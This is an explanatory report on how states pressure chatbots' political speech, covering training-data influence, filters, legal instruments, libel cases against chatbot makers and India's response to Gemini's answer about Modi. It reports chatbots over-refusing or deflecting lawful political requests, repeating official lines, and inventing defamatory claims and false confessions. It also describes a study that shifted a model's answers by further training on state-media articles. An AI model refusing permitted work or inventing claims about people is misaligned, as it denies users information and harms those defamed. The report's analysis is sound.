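# National laws and government pressure on what chatbots say about politics

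## How can a government influence what a chatbot says?

A chatbot is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek, that answers questions and writes text on request in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. People ask chatbots about presidents, wars, massacres and religious minorities, and ask them to draft petitions, protest flyers and rude verse about politicians. This report calls the resulting output political speech. China, India, Turkey, the United States, and the European Union and its members have all tried to prevent, punish or redirect some of it, for reasons ranging from shielding a ruling party to suppressing Holocaust denial.

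Most earlier law on online speech covers intermediaries, which are services such as social networks and search engines that carry what other people say. A state that objects to a post can order the network to remove it. A chatbot writes its answer only when somebody asks, and the same question can produce different words a minute later, so there is little for a removal order to apply to. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that restrictions on a model apply to requests rather than to specific pieces of content. These restrictions are also hard to observe, since outsiders can find and count deleted posts but only the user sees a refusal. A government that wants different answers has to influence the system that produces them or the company that runs it.

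### Where an answer takes shape

There are five points at which somebody can change what users get. The times in the table are rough.

| Layer | Who controls it | Time to change | Where the change applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer selects; publishers and states supply | Months, for a new training run | Every country and product |
| Post-training | The developer | Days to months | Every country, and every copy of the new version |
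| System prompt | Whoever operates the service | Minutes | One service, or one country within it |
| Output filter | Whoever operates the service | Hours to days | One service, or one country within it |
| Blocking by location | The company, or the state through network operators | Hours to days | One country |

States affect the training data mostly by publishing. Their news outlets publish a great deal of free text in many languages, and developers collect it along with the rest of the web. For a 2026 Nature paper, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for Chinese state-coordinated media. About 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents matched, roughly 41 times the figure for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate was as high as 24%.

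The researchers then trained Llama 2, an older model from Meta, further on such articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The experiment shows that training on these articles can shift a model's answers. It leaves open how large the effect is in commercial products, because the articles were concentrated at the end of training rather than making up a percent or two of a huge mixture. Messing, a co-author of the paper, reran the audits on current models and found that they completed phrases from state media more often than the older ones had, though this measures memory rather than slant.

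The share of state media in training data varies widely by language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that by 2025 state media made up 0.19% of English pages in a standard training collection, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. Among the English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, or from 33% to 82% if the outlets' 2022 ratings are used instead of their 2025 ratings. The last part of the rise happened because editorially independent outlets blocked the crawlers that collect web text, while the number of pages from controlled outlets fell much less.

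Many chatbots also search the web while composing an answer, so the same articles can reach them a second time, and much faster than through training. In a test on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues found that supplying a model with one country's state media moved its answers toward that country's claims. English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the largest effect. Developers can also counter this kind of influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of the training text, citing a Latvian regulator's restrictions on Russian state-linked domains as a precedent.

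In post-training, which follows this first phase, the developer teaches the model how to behave, including what to decline. The result is stored in the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, so it is present in every copy. Liu and colleagues tested ten models, partly with requests that differed only in the country they concerned. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the country was China than when it was a foreign or invented one. They also tended to refuse to help organise people, even for peaceful rallies in support of the government. The experiments could not separate the effect of the weights from that of the surrounding service, but the gap appeared even among models that anyone can download, which is evidence that the weights contribute to it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence that models trained on the output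 of DeepSeek's R1 showed the same reticence as R1 itself.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It is plain text, so an operator can rewrite it without retraining the model. In July 2025 xAI, the maker of Grok, deleted an instruction about politically incorrect claims within days of adding it. A business that rents a model usually writes its own prompt. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, wrote its own when it tested ten rented models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board told the models to be helpful and follow instructions exactly, and it switched off the cloud hosts' additional filters. Refusals still varied with the country in question, so the cause probably lies deeper than the prompt and those filters, though the Board could not identify it.

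An output filter is a separate program that checks or blocks answers, and it often leaves visible signs. In May 2024 Microsoft's Copilot began to turn away questions about elections with a stock message. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) attributed this to an extra layer on top of the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) recorded four prompts that DeepSeek's service rejected with the error "Content Exists Risk", and eight that it accepted but returned no answer to. These filters also catch harmless questions. The consumer version of Gemini refused questions about political figures clearly more often overall than most of its rivals, which *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) attributed to its safety filters.

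Social networks often geoblock a post, hiding it from users in one country and leaving it up elsewhere. A chatbot operator has no post to hide, so it must either run a filter only for users in that country or withdraw the service there. The state can also act without the operator's cooperation. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) describes governments and courts ordering internet providers to cut off sites, which the providers do by tampering with address look-ups or inspecting traffic.

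### How the model reaches the user

A chat app such as ChatGPT runs on the company's servers and talks to each user privately. A government can block the app's internet address and press app stores to remove it. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026).

A bot that posts publicly, as Grok does on the social network X, is more exposed to government pressure than one that answers in private chats. Its answers stay public, each at its own web address, so officials can quote them in a complaint and order the network to remove individual answers. If the network refuses, the government may block the whole network, including everything else people post there.

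Developers also sell other companies access to their foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, to build products on. The Oversight Board gives the examples of a bank's customer service tool and a creative writing app. A state can forbid local firms to use a foreign model, or block connections to the model's servers. Finding every product that depends on the model is harder, because a product may have a different name from the model it uses.

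Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A government can block download sites and punish domestic companies that offer the model, but it cannot recall copies already on private machines. Filters on the developer's service do not affect those copies, but any restriction in the weights remains until someone trains it away.

### The instruments of the state

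Governments have used at least seven instruments, some of them binding and some not:

- Statute: China's Interim Measures of 2023 oblige generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", as Pan and Xu recount.
- Approval before release: under the same Measures, services that could sway or mobilise the public must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms first. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing.
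- Advisory, a government letter about what companies should do: in March 2024, after Gemini's answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, India's technology ministry told firms to seek permission before offering under-tested models.
- Takedown or blocking order: a Brazilian court order cut off X and its roughly 21 million users there after the company declined to appoint a legal representative, in an example from Zhang and Sastry.
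- Criminal investigation: prosecutors in Ankara opened one in July 2025 after Grok insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.
- Purchasing condition: a US executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".
- Informal pressure: in July 2025 Missouri's attorney general wrote to four AI companies demanding explanations, after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

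The legal instrument a government uses partly determines which part of a chatbot changes. A company with a day to obey an order cannot retrain a model, so it will edit the system prompt, tighten a filter or block access from that country. A regulator that approves services before release can ask for more extensive changes. Pan and Xu quote the Chinese regulator's account of a campaign from April to July 2025, in which the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and the company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive content.

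A company that is unsure what the rules allow, and that risks punishment for answering but not for refusing, has good reason to refuse too much. Lawyers call this collateral censorship. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese-developed models refused some requests for political criticism that had nothing to do with organising people, and they offer collateral censorship as a reason to expect this.

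### What the user sees

The user sees the result as a refusal, a deflection, a hedged answer or a statement of the official line. Gemini 3 Pro refused when the Oversight Board asked it for a flyer against the King of Thailand, and mentioned lèse-majesté laws, which make insulting a monarch a crime. A deflection avoids the question without openly refusing. When one Chinese model in Pan and Xu's tests was asked about internet censorship, it left out the blocking system known as the Great Firewall and replied that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. A hedged answer gives both sides equal weight and commits to neither, even when the user has insisted on a yes or no. A Chinese model gave the official line when asked about Wei Jingsheng, replying that no official information in China indicated that he was a democracy activist, which he is.

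Researchers classify these outcomes differently, which makes their percentages hard to compare. The Oversight Board counted evasive answers and evenly balanced ones as refusals. Pan and Xu identified refusals by stock phrases in short replies and scored wrong answers separately, which is how they found a model describing Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Liu and colleagues found that non-compliance shifted toward deflection in Chinese, so counting only open refusals would miss some of it.

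Not every refusal is censorship. Some of the refusals in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* came from models that had no information about the politician. A model's own explanation does not help identify why it refused. The Oversight Board saw models refuse to write a flyer criticising leaders such as Xi Jinping, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, then write the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III.

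### The international standard

The main standard for judging restrictions on speech is Article 19 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty in force since 1976. It protects the right to hold opinions, with no exceptions, and the right to seek, receive and impart information across borders. These rights belong to people, and the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* (October 2025), issued by four international monitors of free expression, affirms that AI cannot claim human rights. A state that silences a chatbot therefore restricts its users' freedom to find things out and to get help expressing a view.

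States may limit expression if the limits pass a three-part test. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, sets out the test in detail in *General comment No. 34* (2011).

- Legality: the restriction must rest on a public law, precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, that does not give officials unfettered discretion.
- Legitimate aim: the only permissible grounds are the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals.
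- Necessity and proportionality: the state must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat, and use the least intrusive measure that would work.

Several of the instruments above seem hard to justify under this test, whatever the motive. An advisory of unclear legal force, or a private threat, may not meet the legality requirement. Blocking a whole chatbot over a few answers is hard to defend as proportionate, since the UN Human Rights Committee considers generic bans on sites and systems incompatible with the treaty.

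The Committee says that heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism and that an insult alone does not justify a penalty, and it expresses concern about lèse-majesté laws. It also rejects laws that penalise opinions about historical facts, but the duty under Article 20 to prohibit incitement to hatred still applies. The monitors' declaration applies the same test to AI and adds that restrictions should not end up suppressing political commentary or satire.

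The treaty binds states. The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations endorsed in 2011, apply to companies but create no legal duties of their own. Under Principle 23, a company should comply with all applicable laws and, where these conflict with human rights, seek ways to honour the principles behind those rights. According to the commentary, it should do so to the greatest extent possible and be able to demonstrate its efforts. Principle 19 covers harm that arises through a business partner, such as a customer who builds on a rented model. What the company should do then depends largely on how much leverage it has. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) lists the practical options: complying in another way, challenging the law in court, delaying, "responsible non-compliance", and leaving the country.

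States disagree about how to apply these standards. Defamation is still a crime in 160 countries, according to a UNESCO count cited by the Oversight Board. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it, and several European states punish Holocaust denial despite the Committee's view of laws about history. The dispute now extends to AI. In June 2026 Irene Khan, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, criticised US efforts to influence how other countries regulate AI and technology companies, according to Dawn's *Freedom of expression 'shrinking dangerously'*. The European Union's reply to her report, published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, focused on disinformation and hate speech as risks to human rights. The US government has described European rules against such content as censorship.

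## Who is legally responsible for a chatbot's answer?

When someone posts a lie about a politician on a social network, the politician can sue the author but often cannot sue the network, because a legal rule called a safe harbour protects it. Whether safe harbours also protect chatbot developers matters for political speech, because it determines whether a politician offended by a chatbot's answer can sue the developer directly.

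### What safe harbours are for

Suppose a user posts on a social network that a mayor takes bribes. The network has no practical way to check the claim, and it earns almost nothing from a single post. If the mayor could sue the network as easily as the user, it would make sense for the network to delete the post even if it were true. *Section 230* (2025), a briefing from the American digital rights group EFF, gives this as the reason for the US rule protecting services from such lawsuits. It says Congress saw that users could speak freely online only if the services carrying their speech were protected.

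Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned similarly about search engines in 2018, according to the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026). The federal court said that nobody could find their way around the web without search engines, that a duty to check every page in advance would threaten their existence, and that a search company has no contact with the people who wrote the pages. It therefore required search companies to act only after a specific notice of an obvious violation.

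The US safe harbour is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under *47 USCS § 230*, courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, a company that wants this protection has to show that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, that the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker, and that somebody else provided the information. A social network keeps the protection even if it knows that a post is false and leaves it up. The main exceptions are federal criminal law, intellectual property and some claims about sex trafficking.

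Masnick and Beadon argue in *section 230*, Techdirt's running coverage, that Section 230 matters mainly because it gets baseless cases thrown out early. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, weakened that benefit by ruling that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Cope (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to...* that a company that loses on Section 230 at the start therefore cannot appeal at once, and may have to fight the whole case first.

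Under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for material its users store if it does not know the material is illegal. To keep this protection once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the material or disable access, according to a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*. Van de Kerkhof's *To Host or Not to Host* describes this condition as a balance between hosts, people harmed by illegal content, and the public's freedom of expression. National courts can still order a host to stop an infringement. The protection in India's Section 79 is also conditional. The Digital Services Act places separate duties on large services, whether or not they are liable for a given post.

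### Why a generated answer fits badly

The American and European rules both assume that someone other than the company supplied the words. Stanusch and colleagues note that the Digital Services Act is built around user-generated content, and that even its definition of content moderation covers only material provided by "recipients of the service." A chatbot's answer, however, comes from the company's own system. The user's prompt may still have supplied the allegation, and the system may have drawn on web pages that other people wrote.

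There are three views of who is responsible for a chatbot's answer: the company is the speaker, the company is an intermediary that passes on material from elsewhere, or the user is the author and the chatbot is something like a word processor. The consequences of each view depend on where the answer appears.

| View | Private chat | Public reply by Grok on X | Summary of search results |
|---|---|---|---|
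| Company as speaker | The company answers for a false claim, if the other conditions for libel are met | xAI answers for the reply as for any post of its own | The search company answers for the summary, even if every linked page is lawful |
| Company as intermediary | In the US the company is protected; in the EU it must act once it knows | The same, and there is a specific post to remove | The same treatment as a list of links |
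| User as author | The user answers for what they pass on to others | The person who prompted Grok answers for a reply they did not write | The searcher answers for a text prompted by a few words |

Treating the user as the author works best when the user dictates the content. Someone who tells a chatbot to write that the mayor takes bribes, and then posts the result, has made the accusation. This approach works badly for search summaries, because someone who types a company's name and the word "scam" is asking a question.

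The argument for treating the company as an intermediary is that its model only "remixes" its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that this argument should fail whenever a plaintiff can prove that the false claim did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. Models do invent such claims, an error engineers call hallucination. The argument is stronger when a chatbot repeats a page word for word, so "generated" is probably too coarse a legal category.

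On 24 March 2026, a federal judge in California reached different conclusions about Section 230 in two similar cases against Meta, described in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026). The plaintiffs in both cases had lost money or suffered harm through fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, they complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge held that Section 230 protected the company. In *Bouck v. Meta*, they alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the text, and the judge refused the protection. He accepted that the tool needed "inspiration from the scammers" but held that the resulting language was "still the creation of Meta".

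The *Bouck* ruling suggests that a user's prompt does not make the user the only author. This fits the wording of Section 230, which defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating it. The ruling is a weak precedent because the judge was assuming that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and in June 2026 he dismissed the case because federal securities law barred it.

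Other evidence also suggests that Section 230 may not cover chatbots' answers. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, thinks it does not cover AI-generated answers, according to the magazine Reason. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch suggesting the same during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though a remark at a hearing is not a ruling. Character.AI, a chatbot company facing a lawsuit over harm to a user, had not used Section 230 as a defence when Fortune (2025) reported on its case. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley proposed amending the statute to exclude generative AI. By July 2026, the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson saw courts becoming more reluctant to apply the section to generative AI, at least at the start of a case (*Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, 2026).

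A company that loses the safe harbour is liable only if the plaintiff also wins under ordinary libel law. Chatbot cases have so far depended mostly on whether the plaintiff can meet that law's requirements.

### False claims in a private chat

*Walters v. OpenAI* appears to have been the first lawsuit to allege that a chatbot produced defamatory content, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he provided, but after further attempts it produced a summary that falsely said Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl realised within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and the ABA Journal reports that he never published the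 claim.

Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, on three separate grounds. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the opinion at length:

- Meaning: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He knew that ChatGPT invents things, had seen repeated warnings, and knew that the lawsuit was too recent for its training data.
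- Fault: Walters offered no evidence that OpenAI had been careless by the standards of its trade. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert called its efforts against errors industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut him.
- Damages: Walters conceded that he had suffered none.

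The judge left open the possibility that a chatbot's maker could commit libel. Her reasoning about fault applies most broadly beyond this case. Walters argued that releasing a system known to make mistakes was itself negligent. The judge answered that, under this theory, nobody could operate a model like ChatGPT without being liable for every error, however much care they took. Her reasoning about the reader depends far more on Riehl, who helped OpenAI's defense because he did not believe the answer. A voter who asks about a candidate and believes the answer would be a harder case.

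Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, doubts that warnings will remain effective as people come to rely on chatbots. She expects that a similar claim would also be hard to win in England, but for a different reason. English law requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show when the only person who read the statement didn't believe it. She also thinks English law has not settled who counts as the publisher of an AI-generated statement.

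Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta over its chatbot's false claim that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise on "ideological and political bias" in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. No court ruled on the claim, but a private libel suit gave a political campaigner a role in how a widely used chatbot handles politics. It is unknown whether he changed anything.

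In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google for $15 million. The Delaware Superior Court's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record and that he had joined the Capitol riot. Google does not contend that the outputs are true. It tried to argue that the user is the author, claiming that Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

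On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. Google had argued that Starbuck failed to show damages, publication to other people, or actual malice. It did not raise Section 230, and it accepted for this motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not rule on either point. She treated *Walters* as different because the Georgia judge ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas nobody had yet established which warnings Google's users saw.

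The ruling is not strong evidence for or against Starbuck's case, because Delaware judges let a claim proceed if success is possible, even if it is not probable. Two of his main allegations come from the chatbot's own answers: that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had engineered it to harm people its executives disagree with politically. Chatbots readily invent such confessions, and they do not normally have access to records of other people's conversations. Because no one had yet examined the evidence, the judge declined to rule out that the answers were accurate. The case now moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

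Starbuck's better evidence is probably the two letters he says Google's legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. Actual malice requires a guilty state of mind in the particular people responsible for a publication, and nobody at Google wrote or read these sentences before users saw them. A letter of complaint is one of the few ways to show that somebody there knew about the problem. If courts accept this argument, a company would be fairly safe from liability in the United States until a public figure complains and much less safe afterwards, which is close to how the EU treats hosts.

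### A public reply by Grok

On 6 August 2025, Grok replied in German to a user on X with a list of organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a German campaign group that, according to Grok, received a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

The Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order against xAI on 23 September 2025 (LG Hamburg 2025). It treated Grok's claim as untrue because xAI had the chance to support it and submitted nothing. The court held xAI responsible because the company operates Grok's account and, by presenting Grok's statements there, had adopted them as its own. It also rejected the idea that readers discount what a machine writes, reasoning that users would give Grok's answers particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts.

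The order forbids xAI to repeat the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. *LG Hamburg*, a report by the German technology outlet Heise online, also describes the order as a temporary injunction. The judges issued it without a hearing, and the published text lists as unknown whether it is final. The order deals with xAI's responsibility in two sentences and does not discuss whether xAI might count as a host.

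Treating xAI as the speaker is easier here than in a private chat, because the reply appeared publicly under the company's own account name and the person who prompted it had no control over that account. The Hamburg court took jurisdiction because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that the judges did not rely on the mere fact that people in Germany can use Grok. A company whose chatbot answers in many languages may therefore be sued in many countries.

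### A summary of search results

The Munich case concerned two related publishing companies. When somebody typed the name of their online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, a generated summary above the links, then began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It had mixed up the publishers with other firms, although none of the linked pages connected them to those firms.

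On 28 May 2026, the judges rejected Google's argument that it was only displaying other people's information. They treated the summary as Google's own statement, so the exemption for hosts did not apply. They pointed to its independent wording and structure, and above all to claims that appeared in none of the sources. The reasons for sparing search engines from liability did not apply either. Google cannot investigate every page on the web, but it can compare its summary with its sources, and people can search the web without summaries.

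The links did not help Google. The judges compared users who read only the summary with people who read only a newspaper's front page, reasoning that a headline that makes sense by itself can be defamatory even if the article inside corrects it. The court in *Walters* took nearly the opposite approach, counting the reader's ability to doubt and check the answer in OpenAI's favour. The facts explain some of this difference, since Riehl had seen repeated warnings and the judges in Munich found none in the summary's text.

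The remedies also differ. A German court can order someone to stop making a false statement without finding fault, and can fine them only if they repeat it. Walters and Starbuck sought damages, which American law allows only if the defendant was at fault. The Munich judges did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had already complained twice. Their judgment came in interim proceedings and concerns a business, but the same reasoning would cover a summary that confuses two politicians.

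### How liability suppresses lawful answers

Collateral censorship needs no political motive, and simple arithmetic can produce it. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is unlawful, *F* the penalty if it is, and *V* the value to the company of answering. A company that cares only about money declines when

*p* × *F* > *V*,

or, put differently, when *p* is greater than *V* divided by *F*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Each answer is worth €2 to the company, which receives 10,000 requests of each of three kinds. Its chatbot gives an unlawful answer to 0.01% of questions about politicians' careers, 0.1% of requests for criticism, and 1% of questions about corruption.

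| Penalty per unlawful answer | Company declines if *p* is above | Requests it declines | Unlawful answers prevented | Lawful answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | 0.4% | Corruption | 100 | 9,900 |
| €5,000 | 0.04% | Corruption and criticism | 110 | 19,890 |
| €50,000 | 0.004% | All three kinds | 111 | 29,889 |

Raising the penalty from €500 to €5,000 prevents ten more unlawful answers, but also 9,990 lawful ones. The next increase prevents one more unlawful answer and 9,999 lawful ones. The company has no reason to mind, because *V* includes only its own gain, not what a voter gets from learning about a minister's record.

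Legal costs make this worse because a company pays its lawyers even when it wins. If one answer in 10,000 leads to a suit that costs €50,000 to defend (also invented figures), the expected cost is €5 per answer. The company would then decline to answer even if every answer were certain to be lawful. In *Walters*, OpenAI spent about two years defending itself against a plaintiff who had suffered no damage, using at least six lawyers from three firms by Goldman's count. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer say a wave of expensive suits could come, and point to Delaware's permissive rules on what a complaint must contain.

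The example leaves out a company's other options. It can check a claim against sources, phrase it more carefully or decline only the riskiest part, all of which reduce *p*. How much of this a company does depends on the legal rule. If careful companies escape the penalty, as the Georgia judge's reasoning implies, taking care is worth the expense. If companies must pay for every error however careful they are, declining often costs less. A complaint can also lead a company to filter out a politician's name, because that is the quickest way to stop a model from repeating a false claim about the politician. The filter also blocks every lawful answer about that person.

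### If nobody is liable

With no penalty, by contrast, the company in the example answers everything, gives 111 unlawful answers, and nobody has to compensate the people they concern. The company also has less reason to spend money reducing errors. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that AI-generated text increasingly causes real harm and that its makers should be held responsible for it.

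The Munich judges made this argument most precisely. When a safe harbour protects a social network, the victim can still sue the person who wrote the post. When a model invents a claim, there is no such person. The publishers in Munich could not have sued the owners of the linked pages, who had never said anything about them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victim of a false statement that takes some checking to disprove would have no remedy.

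That is a good reason not to extend the hosts' safe harbour unchanged to invented statements of fact, but it does not justify every penalty. The Munich judges had some grounds for discounting the danger of over-blocking, because Google told them that liability would make AI in search impossible but offered no evidence. The claims in these cases were also checkable, such as whether a man has a criminal conviction or a campaign group takes public money, so a company could reduce its risk by getting the facts right. Where the offence is insulting a leader or endangering public order, checking facts helps much less, *p* is hard to estimate for almost any critical answer, and declining to answer is the safest way to comply.

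## What did India do after Gemini's answer about Modi, and what can it demand now?

India wrote its main rules on online content for intermediaries, but since 2023 its government has tried to apply them to chatbots too. The best-known attempt began with an answer from Google's Gemini. No court ruled on whether the answer was lawful, but less than three weeks after the answer, Google was restricting Gemini's responses to Indian users about parties and candidates.

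### One question about three leaders

In February 2024, an X user posted screenshots of Gemini's answers to questions about whether Narendra Modi, Donald Trump and Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky were fascists. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) gives the wording of the Modi question as "Is Modi a fascist?"

Storyboard18's *MoS Rajeev Chandrasekhar reacts to Gemini AI's response* quotes the answer most fully. Gemini wrote that Modi had "been accused of implementing policies that some experts have characterised as fascist". It said the accusations were based on the Hindu nationalist ideology of his Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), "its crackdown on dissent, and its use of violence against religious minorities".

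Gemini was more guarded about Zelensky and Trump. According to Scroll's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply*, it called the question about Zelensky complex and highly contested. It gave no view on Trump, replying that elections were a complex, fast-changing topic and suggesting a Google search.

The Wire, an Indian news site, summarised Gemini's answer on Modi as a yes, which is too strong because Gemini only reported that people had made the accusation. But when Gemini listed the grounds for the accusation, it presented a crackdown and violence as established facts, and a BJP supporter could reasonably object to that.

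The contrast between the three answers is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Each was a single reply, and Pranesh Prakash, a technology policy expert, pointed out that a model can answer this question one way and later say the opposite. The reply about Trump also resembles a stock message for election topics. If it was one, the model never assessed Trump, so there is nothing to compare with its assessment of Modi.

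A journalist at the news site Firstpost called Gemini "downright malicious" and urged the government to take note. On 23 February Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for electronics and information technology, replied on X that the answers were "direct violations of Rule 3(1)(b)" of India's rules for intermediaries. He said they also violated several provisions of the criminal code but didn't name any.

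Google told an Indian newspaper that it had "worked quickly to address this issue", the South China Morning Post reports. It added that Gemini might not always be reliable on political topics. Chandrasekhar replied, "Sorry, unreliable does not exempt you from law", according to The Tribune's *AI tool ‘not reliable’*. He later said the government had sent Google a notice and Google had apologised, but *‘Sorry’ Google Apologises To India Over Gemini’s Results On PM Modi* (2024) relies on his account alone. The Wire also cites an internal memo in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called some of Gemini's responses biased and unacceptable. The memo is poor evidence about India, because Google was also facing an international row over Gemini's pictures of historical figures at the time.

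This was Chandrasekhar's second such complaint. In November 2023, Bard, as Gemini was then called, had described the pro-government website OpIndia as biased and unreliable. He said that bias in AI systems violated the same rules and that users could file complaints, as Scroll's *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI* recounts.

### Rule 3(1)(b) and Section 79

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act (IT Act) is India's safe harbour. It protects intermediaries from liability for third-party information if they exercise due diligence, according to PSA Legal's *Intermediaries*. The IT Rules of 2021 set out the due diligence requirements, including Rule 3(1)(b).

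The rule mainly concerns what users do. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, explains that an intermediary must tell its users not to post or share certain material, including obscenity, content harmful to children, misinformation and threats to state security. It must also make reasonable efforts to stop users from doing so. A company that neglects these duties can lose its safe harbour, but it is liable only if the material broke another law.

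Chandrasekhar's accusation fits this rule badly. Prateek Waghre, then head of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, told Scroll that the rules contain nothing about bias. The nearest category is misinformation, but people had in fact accused Modi of fascist policies. The claim about violence against minorities would be easier to dispute, but Chandrasekhar did not say which words he considered false.

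It is also doubtful that the rule covers text a company's own model writes. Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer, argued that it does not, because the rule deals with third-party information. A chatbot that has learned from millions of opinions about Modi is not passing on any one of them. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, noted that the 2021 rules do not explicitly classify AI models as either intermediaries or publishers. Tripathy, however, treats ChatGPT as an intermediary to which the rules apply directly.

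Google might not have gained much by winning this argument. If Gemini is not an intermediary, Rule 3(1)(b) does not apply to its answers, but Section 79 does not protect Google either, and the company could be liable under criminal and libel law as their author. If Gemini is an intermediary, the government can threaten to remove that protection. A company in Google's position therefore has some reason to change the chatbot and leave the question open.

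### The advisories of 1 and 15 March 2024

A week after the minister's post, his ministry (MeitY) sent companies an advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), and two weeks later replaced it. The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan compared the two texts clause by clause.

| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Companies need it before offering an under-tested or unreliable model to Indian users | Dropped |
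| Label on the model | Companies must warn users that answers may be wrong, and may use a consent pop-up | Kept, with a pop-up or something equivalent |
| Bias | Services must not permit any bias or discrimination | Kept |
| Elections | Services must not threaten the integrity of the electoral process | Kept |
| Unlawful content | Services must not let users create or share, with AI, anything Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits | Kept |
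| Marks on synthetic content | Companies should embed a permanent identifier in text, sound or images that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake | Kept, and extended to identify whoever alters the content |
| Status report | Companies must send one within 15 days | Dropped, though companies must still comply at once |

The ministry dropped clauses about launching a product but kept those most relevant to political speech, which remained vague. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan note that the revised advisory does not specify what would count as a threat to the electoral process. Tripathy calls the bias clause onerous, since bias can enter a model at any stage from design to deployment and some of it appears only in use. A company could therefore launch a chatbot without asking permission and still not know which answers about Modi the ministry would accept.

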